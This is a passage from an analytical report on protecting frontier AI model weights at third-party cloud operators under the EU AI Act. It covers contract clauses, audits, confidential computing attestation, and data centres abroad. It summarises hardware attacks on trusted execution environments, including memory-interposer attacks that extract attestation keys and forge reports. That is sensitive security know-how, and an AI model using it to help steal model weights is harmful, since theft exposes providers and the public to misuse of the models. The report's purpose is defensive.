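The contract also gives CoreWeave no duty or right to examine OpenAI's data for information subject to special legal requirements. This helps keep the data secret, but it also means CoreWeave cannot be expected to notice that a server holds a systemic-risk model and needs more protection, so OpenAI would have to tell CoreWeave.

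CoreWeave must give OpenAI information about its security standards on request. The main text contains no right to inspect a data centre and no requirement for background checks, though the missing exhibit may cover both.

OpenAI has the right to test CoreWeave's systems, but it must give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information (or both companies' information, where the tested system follows OpenAI's specifications). OpenAI may disclose them if a public authority orders it to or the law requires it. It is doubtful that this exception covers a Model Report, since the Code is voluntary. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to attach available reports from outside security reviews, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. OpenAI might therefore find a serious weakness at CoreWeave without the AI Office seeing the test results,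 unless the Office formally demands them.

The liability terms would probably cause a dispute after a theft. CoreWeave's liability is capped for breaches of the security standards, at an amount it redacted, but uncapped for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and breaches of confidentiality. A single lapse might breach both the standards and confidentiality. The contract also lets OpenAI treat fines owed to "a state or federal governmental agency" as direct damages, which makes them easier to recover, but a European Commission fine does not fit that phrase well.

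CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is looser in several respects. CoreWeave can decline feasible requests for extra features. It may access Meta's data when needed to provide the service, and may suspend the service at its own discretion to protect its network. It promises only "appropriate steps" to make its subcontractors follow the security standards. When the contract ends, CoreWeave deletes the data if Meta asks, after a recovery period whose length CoreWeave redacted. A model provider would still have to protect any weights left on the machines during that period. The agreement also bars CoreWeave from telling a regulator about a breach without Meta's approval, unless the law requires it to.

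Customers who accept standard terms can get weaker protection than either company. CoreWeave's terms for its ARENA service let it use customer data in ways "necessary or useful" for providing the service. Its licence to use OpenAI's data is "solely and exclusively" for that purpose and omits the word "useful".

OpenAI asks for more when it is clearly the stronger party. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* requires subcontractors to screen and train the people they assign, and to regularly confirm that the list of those people is accurate. These people may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could hardly stop CoreWeave from serving Meta, but it could ask for a named group of technicians who work only on the machines OpenAI uses. That would also make it much easier to check who has been vetted.

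### How a clause gets lost on the way to the landlord

Suppose CoreWeave keeps OpenAI's machines in a building that it leases, and OpenAI wants background checks on everyone who could reach a running server. The requirement passes through several contracts:

1. OpenAI includes the checks in its contract with CoreWeave, which promises that it and its approved subcontractors will carry them out.
2. CoreWeave signed its lease two years earlier. The lease requires the landlord to provide guards and locks of a normal commercial standard, and does not mention background checks.
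3. The landlord hires a security company, whose guards have keys to the server hall. Nobody has promised OpenAI, CoreWeave or the landlord that those guards have clean records.

The lease does not contain the clause, and CoreWeave cannot change the lease without the landlord's consent. Whether this puts CoreWeave in breach may depend on whether a landlord is a "subcontractor". OpenAI could argue that the building is a material part of the service, and CoreWeave could reply that renting premises is not subcontracting. If OpenAI won, it would have a claim for money against CoreWeave, but it still could not order the landlord to replace a guard.

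Reporting deadlines also add up along the chain. If the landlord has three days to report a break-in to CoreWeave, CoreWeave has three days to tell OpenAI, and OpenAI has five days to tell the AI Office, eleven days can pass without anyone missing a deadline. If the landlord and CoreWeave each had one day, the total would fall to seven.

The right to test is also weaker when CoreWeave leases the building. OpenAI may test the systems that CoreWeave and its subcontractors use for the service, but CoreWeave cannot authorise a simulated break-in there. The testers would need the landlord's permission, because without it they might be committing burglary.

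A provider can avoid much of this by reading the lease's security terms before it signs with the operator. It can also ask the landlord to sign a short agreement directly with the provider. Where the building allows it, a better solution is for the operator to put its own locks and guards around the server hall, so that the landlord's staff have no reason to enter. The provider then has fewer people to vet and relies on fewer contractual promises.

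### What evidence reaches the provider

Even a complete set of clauses only establishes what the operator has promised, so the provider mostly has to rely on certificates, auditors' reports, visits and tests to find out whether the operator keeps those promises.

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working system for managing security risks within a stated scope. The operator chooses that scope, so a certificate for its older sites may not cover a new building in Texas.

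A SOC 2 report is more informative, because an accounting firm describes the operator's security controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the failures the auditor found. Auditors often exclude controls run by the operator's suppliers (the "carve-out" method). If the operator's landlord supplies the security guards, for example, the report may contain no test of them, in which case the provider has to ask for a separate report on the landlord.

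A site visit gives better evidence about a particular building. The provider's inspectors can compare the serial numbers in the racks with the registry, look for devices that nobody can explain, and ask where last month's failed drives went. They learn most from unannounced visits. But every visitor is a security risk, and other tenants may object to a rival's staff walking past their machines. DORA lets banks and suppliers agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights. The European Commission's NIS2 regulation is less demanding, since a contract can include either a right to audit or a right to receive audit reports, and operators will usually prefer to provide reports.

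EU financial companies can also pool their audits, so that one team examines a common supplier for several customers. Model providers that share a supplier could do the same, as OpenAI and Meta both rent from CoreWeave. A pooled audit would work well for what the customers share, such as the badge system and the management network. Each provider would still need its own check of the machines that hold its weights, and would have to trust the auditors not to pass on what they learned to its rivals.

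Appendix 4.5 of the Code covers this kind of assurance. Samwald and colleagues call for frequent red-teaming of network and physical access, periodic tests of staff integrity, and intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices. On a rented cluster, a provider needs the operator's cooperation for much of this. It cannot install detection software on the operator's management network, and it would be reckless to test whether a technician would sell a drive without the knowledge of the technician's employer.

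The appendix also provides for regular independent reviews, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate". This condition suits rented infrastructure poorly, because a provider can have the expertise but lack access. Anthropic may employ better security experts than any auditor, but they will learn little about a building if Amazon does not let them in. An independent reviewer may learn more, because Amazon could show an outsider things that it would not show a company with competing models. A provider that rents should therefore treat limited access as a reason for an outside review, even though the Code mentions only limited expertise.

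A certificate specifically for hosting model weights would help. The EU could develop one under its cybersecurity certification framework. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a legislative proposal from the European Commission, would replace that framework.

### Whether a good contract makes protection adequate

A provider with strong clauses and clean audit reports might argue as follows:

1. Article 55 requires an adequate level of protection.
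2. The contract obliges the operator to provide that level.
3. Independent auditors have found that the operator does what it promised.
4. The protection is therefore adequate.

The argument holds only as far as the evidence in step 3 supports it, so a provider cannot rely on step 2 alone. Article 55 concerns how well the weights are actually protected, and a broken promise gives the provider only a legal claim.

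If the weights are stolen, damages can compensate OpenAI for lost business, up to any limit in the contract. They don't recover the weights or help people harmed with the stolen model, whom the security duty is meant to protect. Defenders of contracts reply that the threat of damages makes operators careful, and that audit and termination rights work before anything goes wrong. That is true for a provider that uses its rights, but less convincing for one that has nowhere else to run its model and will not leave, whatever the auditors find.

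The operator may also have more bargaining power than its customer. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells its models and hosts them, and large-scale computing capacity is scarce. But sometimes the customer is the stronger party. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its OpenAI contracts at about $22.4 billion in September 2025, which helps to explain why OpenAI obtained better terms than CoreWeave's ordinary customers. Such a customer has the most influence before it signs. Ludlow (2025), in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*, reported that OpenAI's payments under the May 2025 extension run through 2029, so OpenAI cannot easily threaten to leave to get a missing clause added.

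A model provider with less bargaining power can still reasonably ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft to protect its weights at least as well as they protect their own. All three have signed the Code for their own models, so they would find this hard to refuse on grounds of cost or feasibility. The same clause in a contract with CoreWeave would give less assurance, because the company mainly rents out machines and may have nothing of its own that needs comparable protection.

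The evidence in step 3 may also concern the wrong threat. A SOC 2 auditor examines controls that the operator's management designed and runs, relying largely on documents and access that management provides. The audit is useful evidence about careless technicians, ordinary burglars and poorly managed passwords, but weak evidence about theft that management orders, because managers could arrange an exception and keep it out of the auditor's sample. Unannounced inspections and red-teaming make this harder, but the inspectors still see only the rooms and logs that the operator shows them.

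How much a contract can achieve therefore depends on which threats the Security Goal covers. If the goal is to protect only against outside criminals and individual insiders, good clauses, with regular checks by the provider that the operator follows them, could make up a large part of adequate protection. If the goal also includes protection against the operator's management, the provider needs a safeguard that keeps working even if the operator breaks the contract.

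## Confidential computing and whether it hides weights from the machine's owner

Confidential computing is the main candidate for a safeguard that would still work if the cloud operator broke its contract. It keeps the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the hypervisor and any other software the operator controls.

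### From the chip's secret to the release of the key

Several chip makers sell a version of this. AMD's is called SEV-SNP, and Asad, McClurg and Woodhead describe it in detail in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Intel's equivalent, TDX, follows much the same sequence:

1. AMD builds a secret into each chip by setting microscopic fuses during manufacture. A small security processor on the chip uses the secret to sign statements, and AMD publishes certificates with which anyone can check the signatures. The operator's software cannot read the security processor's memory, whatever its privileges.
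2. When the model provider's virtual machine starts, the security processor measures it. This means computing a fingerprint of the initial software, which would change if someone altered a single character.
3. The security processor creates a random encryption key for that virtual machine alone. The chip then encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data. It also detects attempts by the hypervisor to alter the data or swap in an old copy.
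4. The provider's key server, which can be in another country, sends the virtual machine a random number. The security processor signs a report that contains the number and the fingerprint. This signed report is the attestation.
5. The key server checks the report. If the report passes, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The last step involves three checks, which Bicakci (2026) lists in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the fingerprint must match software that the provider has approved, and the random number must be fresh so that an attacker can't replay an old report. The operator can start any program on its own machine, but a program with the wrong fingerprint gets no key. If the machine has GPUs, the provider also checks a signed report from each one.

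### One terabyte of weights on its way to the GPUs

Suppose a provider loads a trillion one-byte weights onto a rented server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The weights take up 1 TB, or 125 GB per GPU, and each GPU has about 183 GB of usable memory.

| Where the weights are | Their condition | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's storage and storage network | Encrypted with the provider's key | Nobody at the operator, if the provider keeps the key elsewhere |
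| The processor | Readable while the provider's software unpacks them | The provider's software |
| Main memory | Encrypted with the virtual machine's own key | Not the hypervisor; possibly someone who attaches a device to the memory |
| The link from the processor to each GPU | Encrypted again for the journey | Nobody who taps the link |
| GPU memory | Probably readable, behind access controls | Programs that the provider runs on the GPU; possibly someone who can probe the hardware |
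| The links between the eight GPUs | Encrypted | Nobody who taps the links |

Researchers disagree about whether confidential computing encrypts model weights in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues, whose software for scattering weights came up earlier, say that the weights are unencrypted there and protected only by access controls, because encrypting them would slow down every calculation. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too. But their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts omits GPU memory and includes only the link to the processor, the commands sent to the GPU and the links between GPUs, so Jain and colleagues are probably right. Whether or not the memory is encrypted, the access controls should stop a remote administrator from reading the weights,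 but they may not stop someone who can probe the hardware. GPU memory is much harder to tap than a memory module in a slot, because it sits in the same package as the chip.

Encryption slows the loading of weights. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second on the encrypted link to a GPU in most of their tests. At that speed, eight GPUs loading at once would each receive their 125 GB in 12.5 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds without encryption. The delay hardly matters for a service that keeps the same weights in memory for days, but it matters more for a provider that often swaps models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping was slower in confidential mode.

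### Protecting weights and protecting prompts

Many products use confidential computing to protect users' prompts but offer no guarantee about weights. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, lists the companies that could read a customer's data in an ordinary hosted service, including the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself. To protect weights, the model provider's key server has to check the attestation, because the weights are the provider's secret.

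A system can protect users' prompts without protecting the model's weights, or the reverse. An operator could keep a readable copy of the model on an ordinary drive, then load it into a trusted execution environment that receives encrypted prompts. The operator would still have the weights, even though the prompts were safe. A provider could also hide its weights from Amazon while recording every prompt itself.

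One system can protect both the weights and the prompts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that if the provider's key server releases the weights only to the environment that protects the prompts, a thief has to break the same defence to get either. The essay gives a probability of about 70 per cent that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027. Customers will mostly hear about them as privacy products, so a provider that wants credit for protecting its weights will need to document that protection separately.

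Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a published design for such a system. When Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, announced the design, it gave the security of weights and the privacy of users' data as joint aims. The document covers design principles and security risks, so it is good evidence that Anthropic understood the problem by June 2025, but not that any particular data centre uses the design.

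Gekker and colleagues' July 2026 agenda ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and describes joint projects, by Amazon with Anthropic and by Microsoft with OpenAI, to bring it into everyday inference. Gekker and colleagues also report that the field has no common standard for checking attestations from different makers' chips. A provider that rents from several clouds therefore has to build and maintain several versions of the check.

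### Which chips support it

Nvidia's H100 has had a confidential mode since 2023, and Google began offering confidential H100 machines in its managed cluster service in May 2025, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The newer B200 supports confidential computing across eight linked GPUs in one server. Nvidia markets its Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 GPUs, as its first system to extend the protection to a whole rack. Asad and Grunseid measured only a single server, so their results are a poor guide to how such a rack performs.

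Google runs its Private AI Compute service on its own TPU chips and says that not even Google can see users' data. That claim is about prompts, and Google owns both the chips and the model, so it does not establish that Anthropic, which rents TPUs, can check a TPU remotely before sending it weights.

Gekker and colleagues say companies could build confidential computing today on hardware including the H100, AMD's MI300, and Amazon's Trainium chips and Nitro server technology. Trainium matters to Anthropic because Amazon filled the New Carlisle campus with it.

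Who signs an attestation matters as much as the chip's features. If OpenAI rents Nvidia GPUs from CoreWeave, the attestations come from Nvidia and from Intel or AMD, none of which operates the data center. Amazon designs Nitro and signs its attestations, so Anthropic would be relying on Amazon to vouch for Amazon's own machine. That still helps protect against a technician or an outside hacker, who does not have Amazon's signing key. It offers little protection against Amazon's management, which could order a false signature. The same would be true of an attestation that Google signs for its own TPUs.

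### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. With it on, well-configured inference was about 1 to 3 per cent slower, while common software without the necessary patches was 30 to 40 per cent slower. They work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in finding a small slowdown, but they report the unfavourable results in full.

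The difference arises because confidential mode barely affects the GPU's calculations but adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the processor sends to it. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The added delay raised the time per step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, so output fell by a third. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this loss.

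Encrypting traffic between GPUs also slows the model, and better software cannot remove this slowdown. A 229-billion-weight model ran about 3 per cent slower on eight GPUs and 1.5 per cent slower on four. The slowdown is greatest for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt. It was about 14 per cent with answers of 256 tokens and about 1 per cent with answers of 2,048 tokens. Jain and colleagues' estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is therefore plausible for some workloads but too high for a well-tuned service with long answers.

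Confidential mode slows training more. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11 to 13 per cent longer in the standard number format, and 24 per cent longer in a more compact format that usually saves time. They did not test training across several servers, where the slowdown would probably be greater. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on current hardware, so the data has to pass through the processors on the 10 GB-a-second link. A common network connection for a training GPU carries 50 GB a second. A new standard called TDISP would restore direct access by letting the network card join the protected area, but the server they tested did not support it.

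Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1. If the same percentages applied there, a 3 per cent loss would waste about $38 million of computing a month, and a 12 per cent loss about $150 million. A provider could reasonably pay $38 million a month to protect its best model, but $150 million would be a serious expense. Nobody has published a figure for the loss on a training run across thousands of GPUs.

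Confidential mode also disables the tools engineers use to see in detail what a GPU is doing, because those tools could leak protected data. Without them, a slow or faulty cluster is harder to repair.

### The claim that the operator cannot read the weights

A provider that uses confidential computing might tell a regulator that the operator cannot read its weights. The argument for this claim has four premises:

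1. The operator stores and carries the weights only in encrypted form and does not hold the key.
2. The key goes only to a genuine chip that is running approved software.
3. The approved software does not give the weights to anyone.
4. While the weights are in use, the hardware keeps out everyone else, including people who can touch the machine.

The provider can make the first premise true by encrypting the weights itself and keeping the key on its own server, not in the operator's key service.

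The second premise holds only if nobody can extract the signing secret inside each chip. Someone who does can forge a report for any computer, including one with no protection, and the provider's key server will accept it. The chip's manufacturer must also be honest and keep its own keys safe. As Asad and colleagues put it, the technology replaces trust in many companies with trust in one.

The third premise, that the approved software is safe, is the provider's own responsibility on a rented cluster, where it writes or chooses the software. An attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If someone hid a back door in the approved software, the chip would measure and sign it as usual. In a managed model service, the operator may write much of the software that handles the weights. Amazon would then need Anthropic's approval for each new version, and Anthropic would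 need to read the code, since the fingerprint of unread code proves very little. Security updates make this difficult because each one changes the fingerprint and there is pressure to install it quickly.

The fourth premise is false for current products, because their makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. They also exclude many side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or patterns in encrypted memory. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. AMD's newer chips can hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which closes that route for a remote administrator.

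### Attacks with a device in the memory slot

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that showed how cheaply someone with access to a server can defeat these protections. Each attack used a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. Chips that can protect a large amount of memory encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a major cause of the weakness.

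| Attack | What it achieved | Equipment cost | Access it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Extracted secrets from protected Intel and AMD servers with older memory (DDR4) | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard, and high privileges on the machine |
| WireTap (2025) | Recovered protected data from Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | Access to the motherboard |
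| TEE.fail (2025) | Extracted Intel's attestation keys on current DDR5 memory and forged reports with them; also extracted keys from software on AMD's newest chips | Under $1,000 | Access to the motherboard, and control of the operating system |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | Extracted the secret behind attestation on an older generation of AMD chips | No special hardware | Software access only |

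The figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, one of the universities that developed the attack, and those for WireTap come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Intel and AMD had already blocked an earlier attack of this type, BadRAM, with software updates, but Battering RAM worked despite them.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for model weights. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they took the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then use the key to sign reports for a computer that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. A thief who did this to a model provider could take the encrypted files from storage, present a forged report, and receive the decryption key, without having to copy a terabyte out of a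 protected server.

The researchers mainly targeted blockchain services that let strangers join with machines in their own homes, where physical access is easy. They did not steal a large company's model. A large data centre is harder to enter, but the operator's staff are already inside, and the attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

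Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. A company of Amazon's size could always have afforded that, but now that the equipment costs under $1,000, a single technician could too. The technician would still need control of the operating system, so an operator can reduce this risk by separating the people who repair machines from those who administer them. This separation does not protect against management, which directs both groups.

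The 2026 attack on older AMD chips needs only software, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), so guards and locks do not prevent it. A provider can refuse to send keys to that generation of chips if it keeps track of which chips researchers have broken.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel kept its earlier position on such attacks in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to Battering RAM, that it plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

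This position is consistent, because the makers designed the technology to stop software attacks and published its limits before the researchers built their devices. Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm the limits were in the right place. A hospital worried about a hacker in Amazon's network still gets most of the protection it paid for.

Confidential computing does not protect a model provider's weights if the attacker is Amazon itself. Asad and colleagues point out that in today's clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware. The technology guards against attacks through the hypervisor but relies on the company not to tamper with the server. This is reasonable if the attacker is one dishonest administrator or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor. If the company's management is the attacker, it can combine its control of the hypervisor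 with its physical access to the server.

The building's owner therefore has exactly the access that the chip makers exclude from their security promises. If the first three premises hold, a provider can fairly claim that the operator's administrators cannot read the weights through software. Claiming that the operator cannot read them at all goes beyond what Intel and AMD promise.

### Remedies for physical access

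The most direct remedy is to guard the machines. *TEE Anchor* reasonably argues that servers in a well-guarded data centre resist these attacks better, because an attacker has to install the device by hand. But guards employed by the operator protect the weights from everyone except the operator. On a leased campus, a provider can use its own guards and let the landlord's staff in only under escort. On a rented cluster, the provider would have to negotiate for this, and few operators will want a customer's guards in their data centres.

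RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes much further and proposes sites with strictly separated systems, one-way data links and restricted physical access. RAND thinks proven technology is enough to build them now, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they are too restrictive for general use. Such a site might suit a provider's most dangerous model, but would not suit a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

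Proof of location is meant to counter forged attestation reports. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a scheme in which a provider's key server would accept an attestation only if a second signed statement placed the machine in a known data centre. This would stop a thief from using an extracted key at home. However, the cloud operator certifies the location, and the paper treats the operator as trusted because an attack on its own data centre would damage its reputation. That trust is in doubt for a provider whose Security Goal includes the operator's management among the threats.

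Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter version in which the key server keeps a list of individual processors and refuses all others. A model provider could record each processor's identity while its staff watch the operator install it. A key stolen from any other Intel machine would then be useless, so an attacker would have to tamper with one of the listed servers. This costs little and is probably the best first step for a provider that already uses confidential computing.

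Tamper detection would make such an attack harder to hide. AMD's current firmware, for example, checks the memory for one kind of manipulation at start-up and includes the result in the attestation. Sensors on the case could also warn the provider that someone has opened a server, or erase the server's keys. But technicians routinely open servers to replace failed parts, so somebody has to tell a repair from an attack. The alarm also has to reach the provider by a route the operator can't block. A more ambitious idea is a tamper-resistant hardware module built specifically to hold model weights, which experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked eighth in importance.

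CloakLM, the software by Jain and colleagues that scatters weights in GPU memory, complements confidential computing. Confidential computing is meant to keep out the hypervisor, which CloakLM cannot defend against, while CloakLM makes it harder to reassemble weights captured by probing the GPU. But the serving software needs a map of where it put each piece, so an attacker who broke the processor's protection might find the map as well.

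A lasting repair needs new chips. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted the same data differently each time, but it could protect only 512 MB. Designers of server chips gave up that property to protect up to 1 TB, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining the two is an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a provider that does not trust the operator's management needs physical control of the machines as well as encryption.

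### What "as appropriate" can demand

Appendix 4.2(5) of the Code of Practice aims to prevent unauthorised access to the weights during use. The listed means is "implementing confidential computing as appropriate", using hardware-based, attested trusted execution environments. A provider that switches the protection on but never checks the attestation reports has not implemented this measure, because the environments must be attested.

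The Code does not define "as appropriate", but in its recitals Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The recitals also require measures to be proportionate to the risk. What is appropriate therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, who could otherwise read the weights, and what the available hardware can do at what cost.

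There is a strong case for requiring confidential computing for inference on rented Nvidia machines. Suitable chips have been on sale since 2023, and a careful provider loses only a few per cent of its speed on the B200. Cost alone would not justify a company's decision not to use it for its most capable model. It is even more important for a managed model service, where the operator runs the software, but it achieves little there unless the model provider controls the key and approves each version of that software.

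For large training runs, however, without published results from runs across many servers, a provider can reasonably argue that full protection is not yet appropriate. This does not justify leaving out other measures. The provider can still encrypt its stored checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and keep the keys from the operator. It can also test confidential computing on a smaller cluster and publish the slowdown, so that the question of whether full protection is practical does not stay open for another two years.

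A provider might also object that its chips do not support confidential computing. This objection is fair for a cluster it rented years ago but weaker for a new contract, because the provider chose the chips and could have required that support.

Appendix 4.2(5) cannot reasonably require confidential computing to stop an operator who puts a device in the memory slot, because no mainstream product offers this protection. But the objective covers all unauthorised access during use, and the provider still has to meet its Security Goal. If that goal includes protecting against the operator's management, the provider has to combine confidential computing with physical control or keep the model somewhere else.

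The statement "we use confidential computing" could describe one pilot project or every copy of a model. To be meaningful, a claim that confidential computing protects the weights should state:

- which models, sites and activities it covers, including whether it covers training, and what share of all copies that is;
- which chips it uses, and whether their main memory, GPU memory and links are each encrypted;
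- whom it is meant to keep out, with separate answers for outside hackers, other tenants, the operator's administrators, its technicians and its management;
- who holds the decryption key, and whose server decides when to release it;
- who signs the attestations, and whether that company also runs the machines;
- who wrote the approved software, who reviewed it, and whether debugging access is off;
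- whether any genuine chip can receive the key, or only processors on a list;
- who can physically reach the machines, who guards them, and how the provider would learn of tampering;
- how quickly the provider stops sending keys to a type of chip after researchers break it, and what it does about weights already loaded there.

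## Data centres outside the EU and the states that can reach them

A cloud operator must obey the law of the country where its data centre is, and often the law of its home country too. States can also act without legal process. Most of the largest sites for systemic-risk models are in the United States, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building another in Abu Dhabi.

### The duty follows the model

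Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the model rules to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Amendments in 2026 appear to have left this wording unchanged, judging by euaiact.com's copy of the article. Neither Article 2 nor Article 55 limits where the servers may be. If OpenAI sells a model in France, its duty covers the servers in Texas that hold the weights, and would cover servers in Abu Dhabi too. That includes a copy that serves only Emirati customers, because a thief could use it against Europeans as easily as one stolen from Frankfurt.

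As the law firm Freshfields explains, the Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The Act has no such rule for models, so a laboratory that keeps its model off the EU market has no obligations under Article 55, even if Europeans read text that the model generated.

The EU sets requirements for guarding data centres in other countries only as a condition of selling in its own market, which a company can avoid by not selling there. The EU could give this answer to an American official who objected that it has no authority over how people guard buildings abroad. EU legislators often attach such conditions to market access, and Cooley's *EU AI Act does it affect your organization or not* compares the Act's reach with that of the EU's data protection law.

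In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), the Court of Justice similarly held that the EU could make airlines pay for the emissions of a whole flight to or from Europe, including the part outside European airspace. The case supports the reply only in part because, unlike a server in Abu Dhabi, an aircraft comes to Europe. Such rules also have political limits: the EU suspended the charge for long-distance flights after the United States, China and others objected.

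The reply is weaker when the host state forbids what the EU requires. A provider that cannot satisfy both governments can stop selling in the EU or keep its weights out of that country, and either could be very expensive. How often this would happen depends on what host states actually do. The possibilities differ enough to need separate names:

- **Legal compulsion:** a court or agency orders the cloud operator to hand over data or to help officials get it.
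- **Covert pressure:** a state bribes, threatens or recruits someone with access, or sends its own people into the site, without an order that anyone could contest.
- **Physical attack:** armed forces or saboteurs damage the building. The attacker is usually an enemy of the host state.

### Legal orders to the cloud operator

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities obtain data that a cloud company under US jurisdiction possesses or controls, wherever the company stores it. The authorities need a warrant or another valid order. A warrant for the contents of a customer's files generally requires probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime.

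Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Congress renewed it in 2024, let intelligence agencies compel communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages without a separate warrant for each target. The renewal also extended the law to many companies with access to equipment for storing or transmitting communications, probably including some data-centre operators. This is a more obvious threat to users' prompts than to model weights, because weights are not messages.

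The United Kingdom has comparable powers. Under its Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can secretly order a communications company to keep the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users after press reports of such an order.

These laws matter less for American model providers than people debating them suggest. If the US government wants Claude's weights, it can serve an order on Anthropic without involving Amazon. The operator's nationality matters more for a European provider. If Mistral stored an unreleased model on Amazon's machines in Frankfurt, an American court could order Amazon to produce the files, although Mistral might be beyond the court's reach.

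It is unclear whether adequate protection under Article 55 includes a defence against government orders to hand over data. Recital 115 lists "unauthorised access", and a warrant provides the host state's authorisation but not the provider's. The Act can hardly require Amazon or Mistral to defy a valid order, but it could require Mistral to ensure that Amazon has nothing readable to hand over. Mistral can easily do this for stored weights by encrypting them and keeping the keys. A contract can also require the operator to contest orders and warn its customer, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI partly does, but American courts can forbid the warning.

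### Covert pressure on staff and sites

The Code of Practice requires the Security Goal to cover insiders, including a technician who copies weights because a foreign agent has threatened their family. It requires protection against other attackers, such as the state behind that agent, only if the provider expects them given the model's capabilities. A provider would struggle to argue that no intelligence service will be interested in a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software.

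In Abu Dhabi, the operator has close ties to the state. The AI company G42 leads the planned campus, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A provider that rents from G42 should not assume that the company's management would resist a request from the country's security services, although these ties are not evidence that anyone there plans to steal a model.

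Background checks help only a little, because the host state can start pressuring an employee after the check. A better defence is to require two people from different employers to be present whenever anyone opens a server, so that the state would have to recruit both. The provider can also bring in its own staff from abroad, whose families are harder for the host state to reach. Confidential computing helps against an administrator who works remotely, but current products are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the motherboard. For its strongest models, the provider may have to avoid data centres in that country.

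### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. The strikes damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

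| Site | What happened | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's UAE region | Drones hit two facilities directly | Amazon could not recover data held only in one of the region's three zones, and was still working on the other two |
| Amazon's Bahrain region | A drone landed close to one facility in March; disruption at a second zone in April took the whole region offline | Amazon could not recover data held only in this region, and promised its next update for early 2027 |
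| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Iran's armed forces published a video in April naming it as a potential target | Under construction, with the first 200 MW due in 2026 |

A zone is a group of data centres that Amazon keeps separate from its other groups, so that a fire or power cut affects only one zone. The damage in Bahrain extended across several zones, which was more than this design could withstand. Most customers had moved elsewhere before Amazon declared the data lost.

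There is no public evidence that these sites held the weights of a frontier model. Amazon had opened Bedrock, its managed model service, in both regions, but its announcements, *Amazon Bedrock now available in the Middle East (UAE) Region* (2025) and *Amazon Bedrock is now available in additional Regions* (2025), do not name the models. According to Basudan's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic's Claude models*, customers in both countries could use Claude through global routing. This option lets Amazon process a request in any supported region, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) explains. A customer in Dubai could therefore use Claude even if no copy of it was stored in the Gulf.

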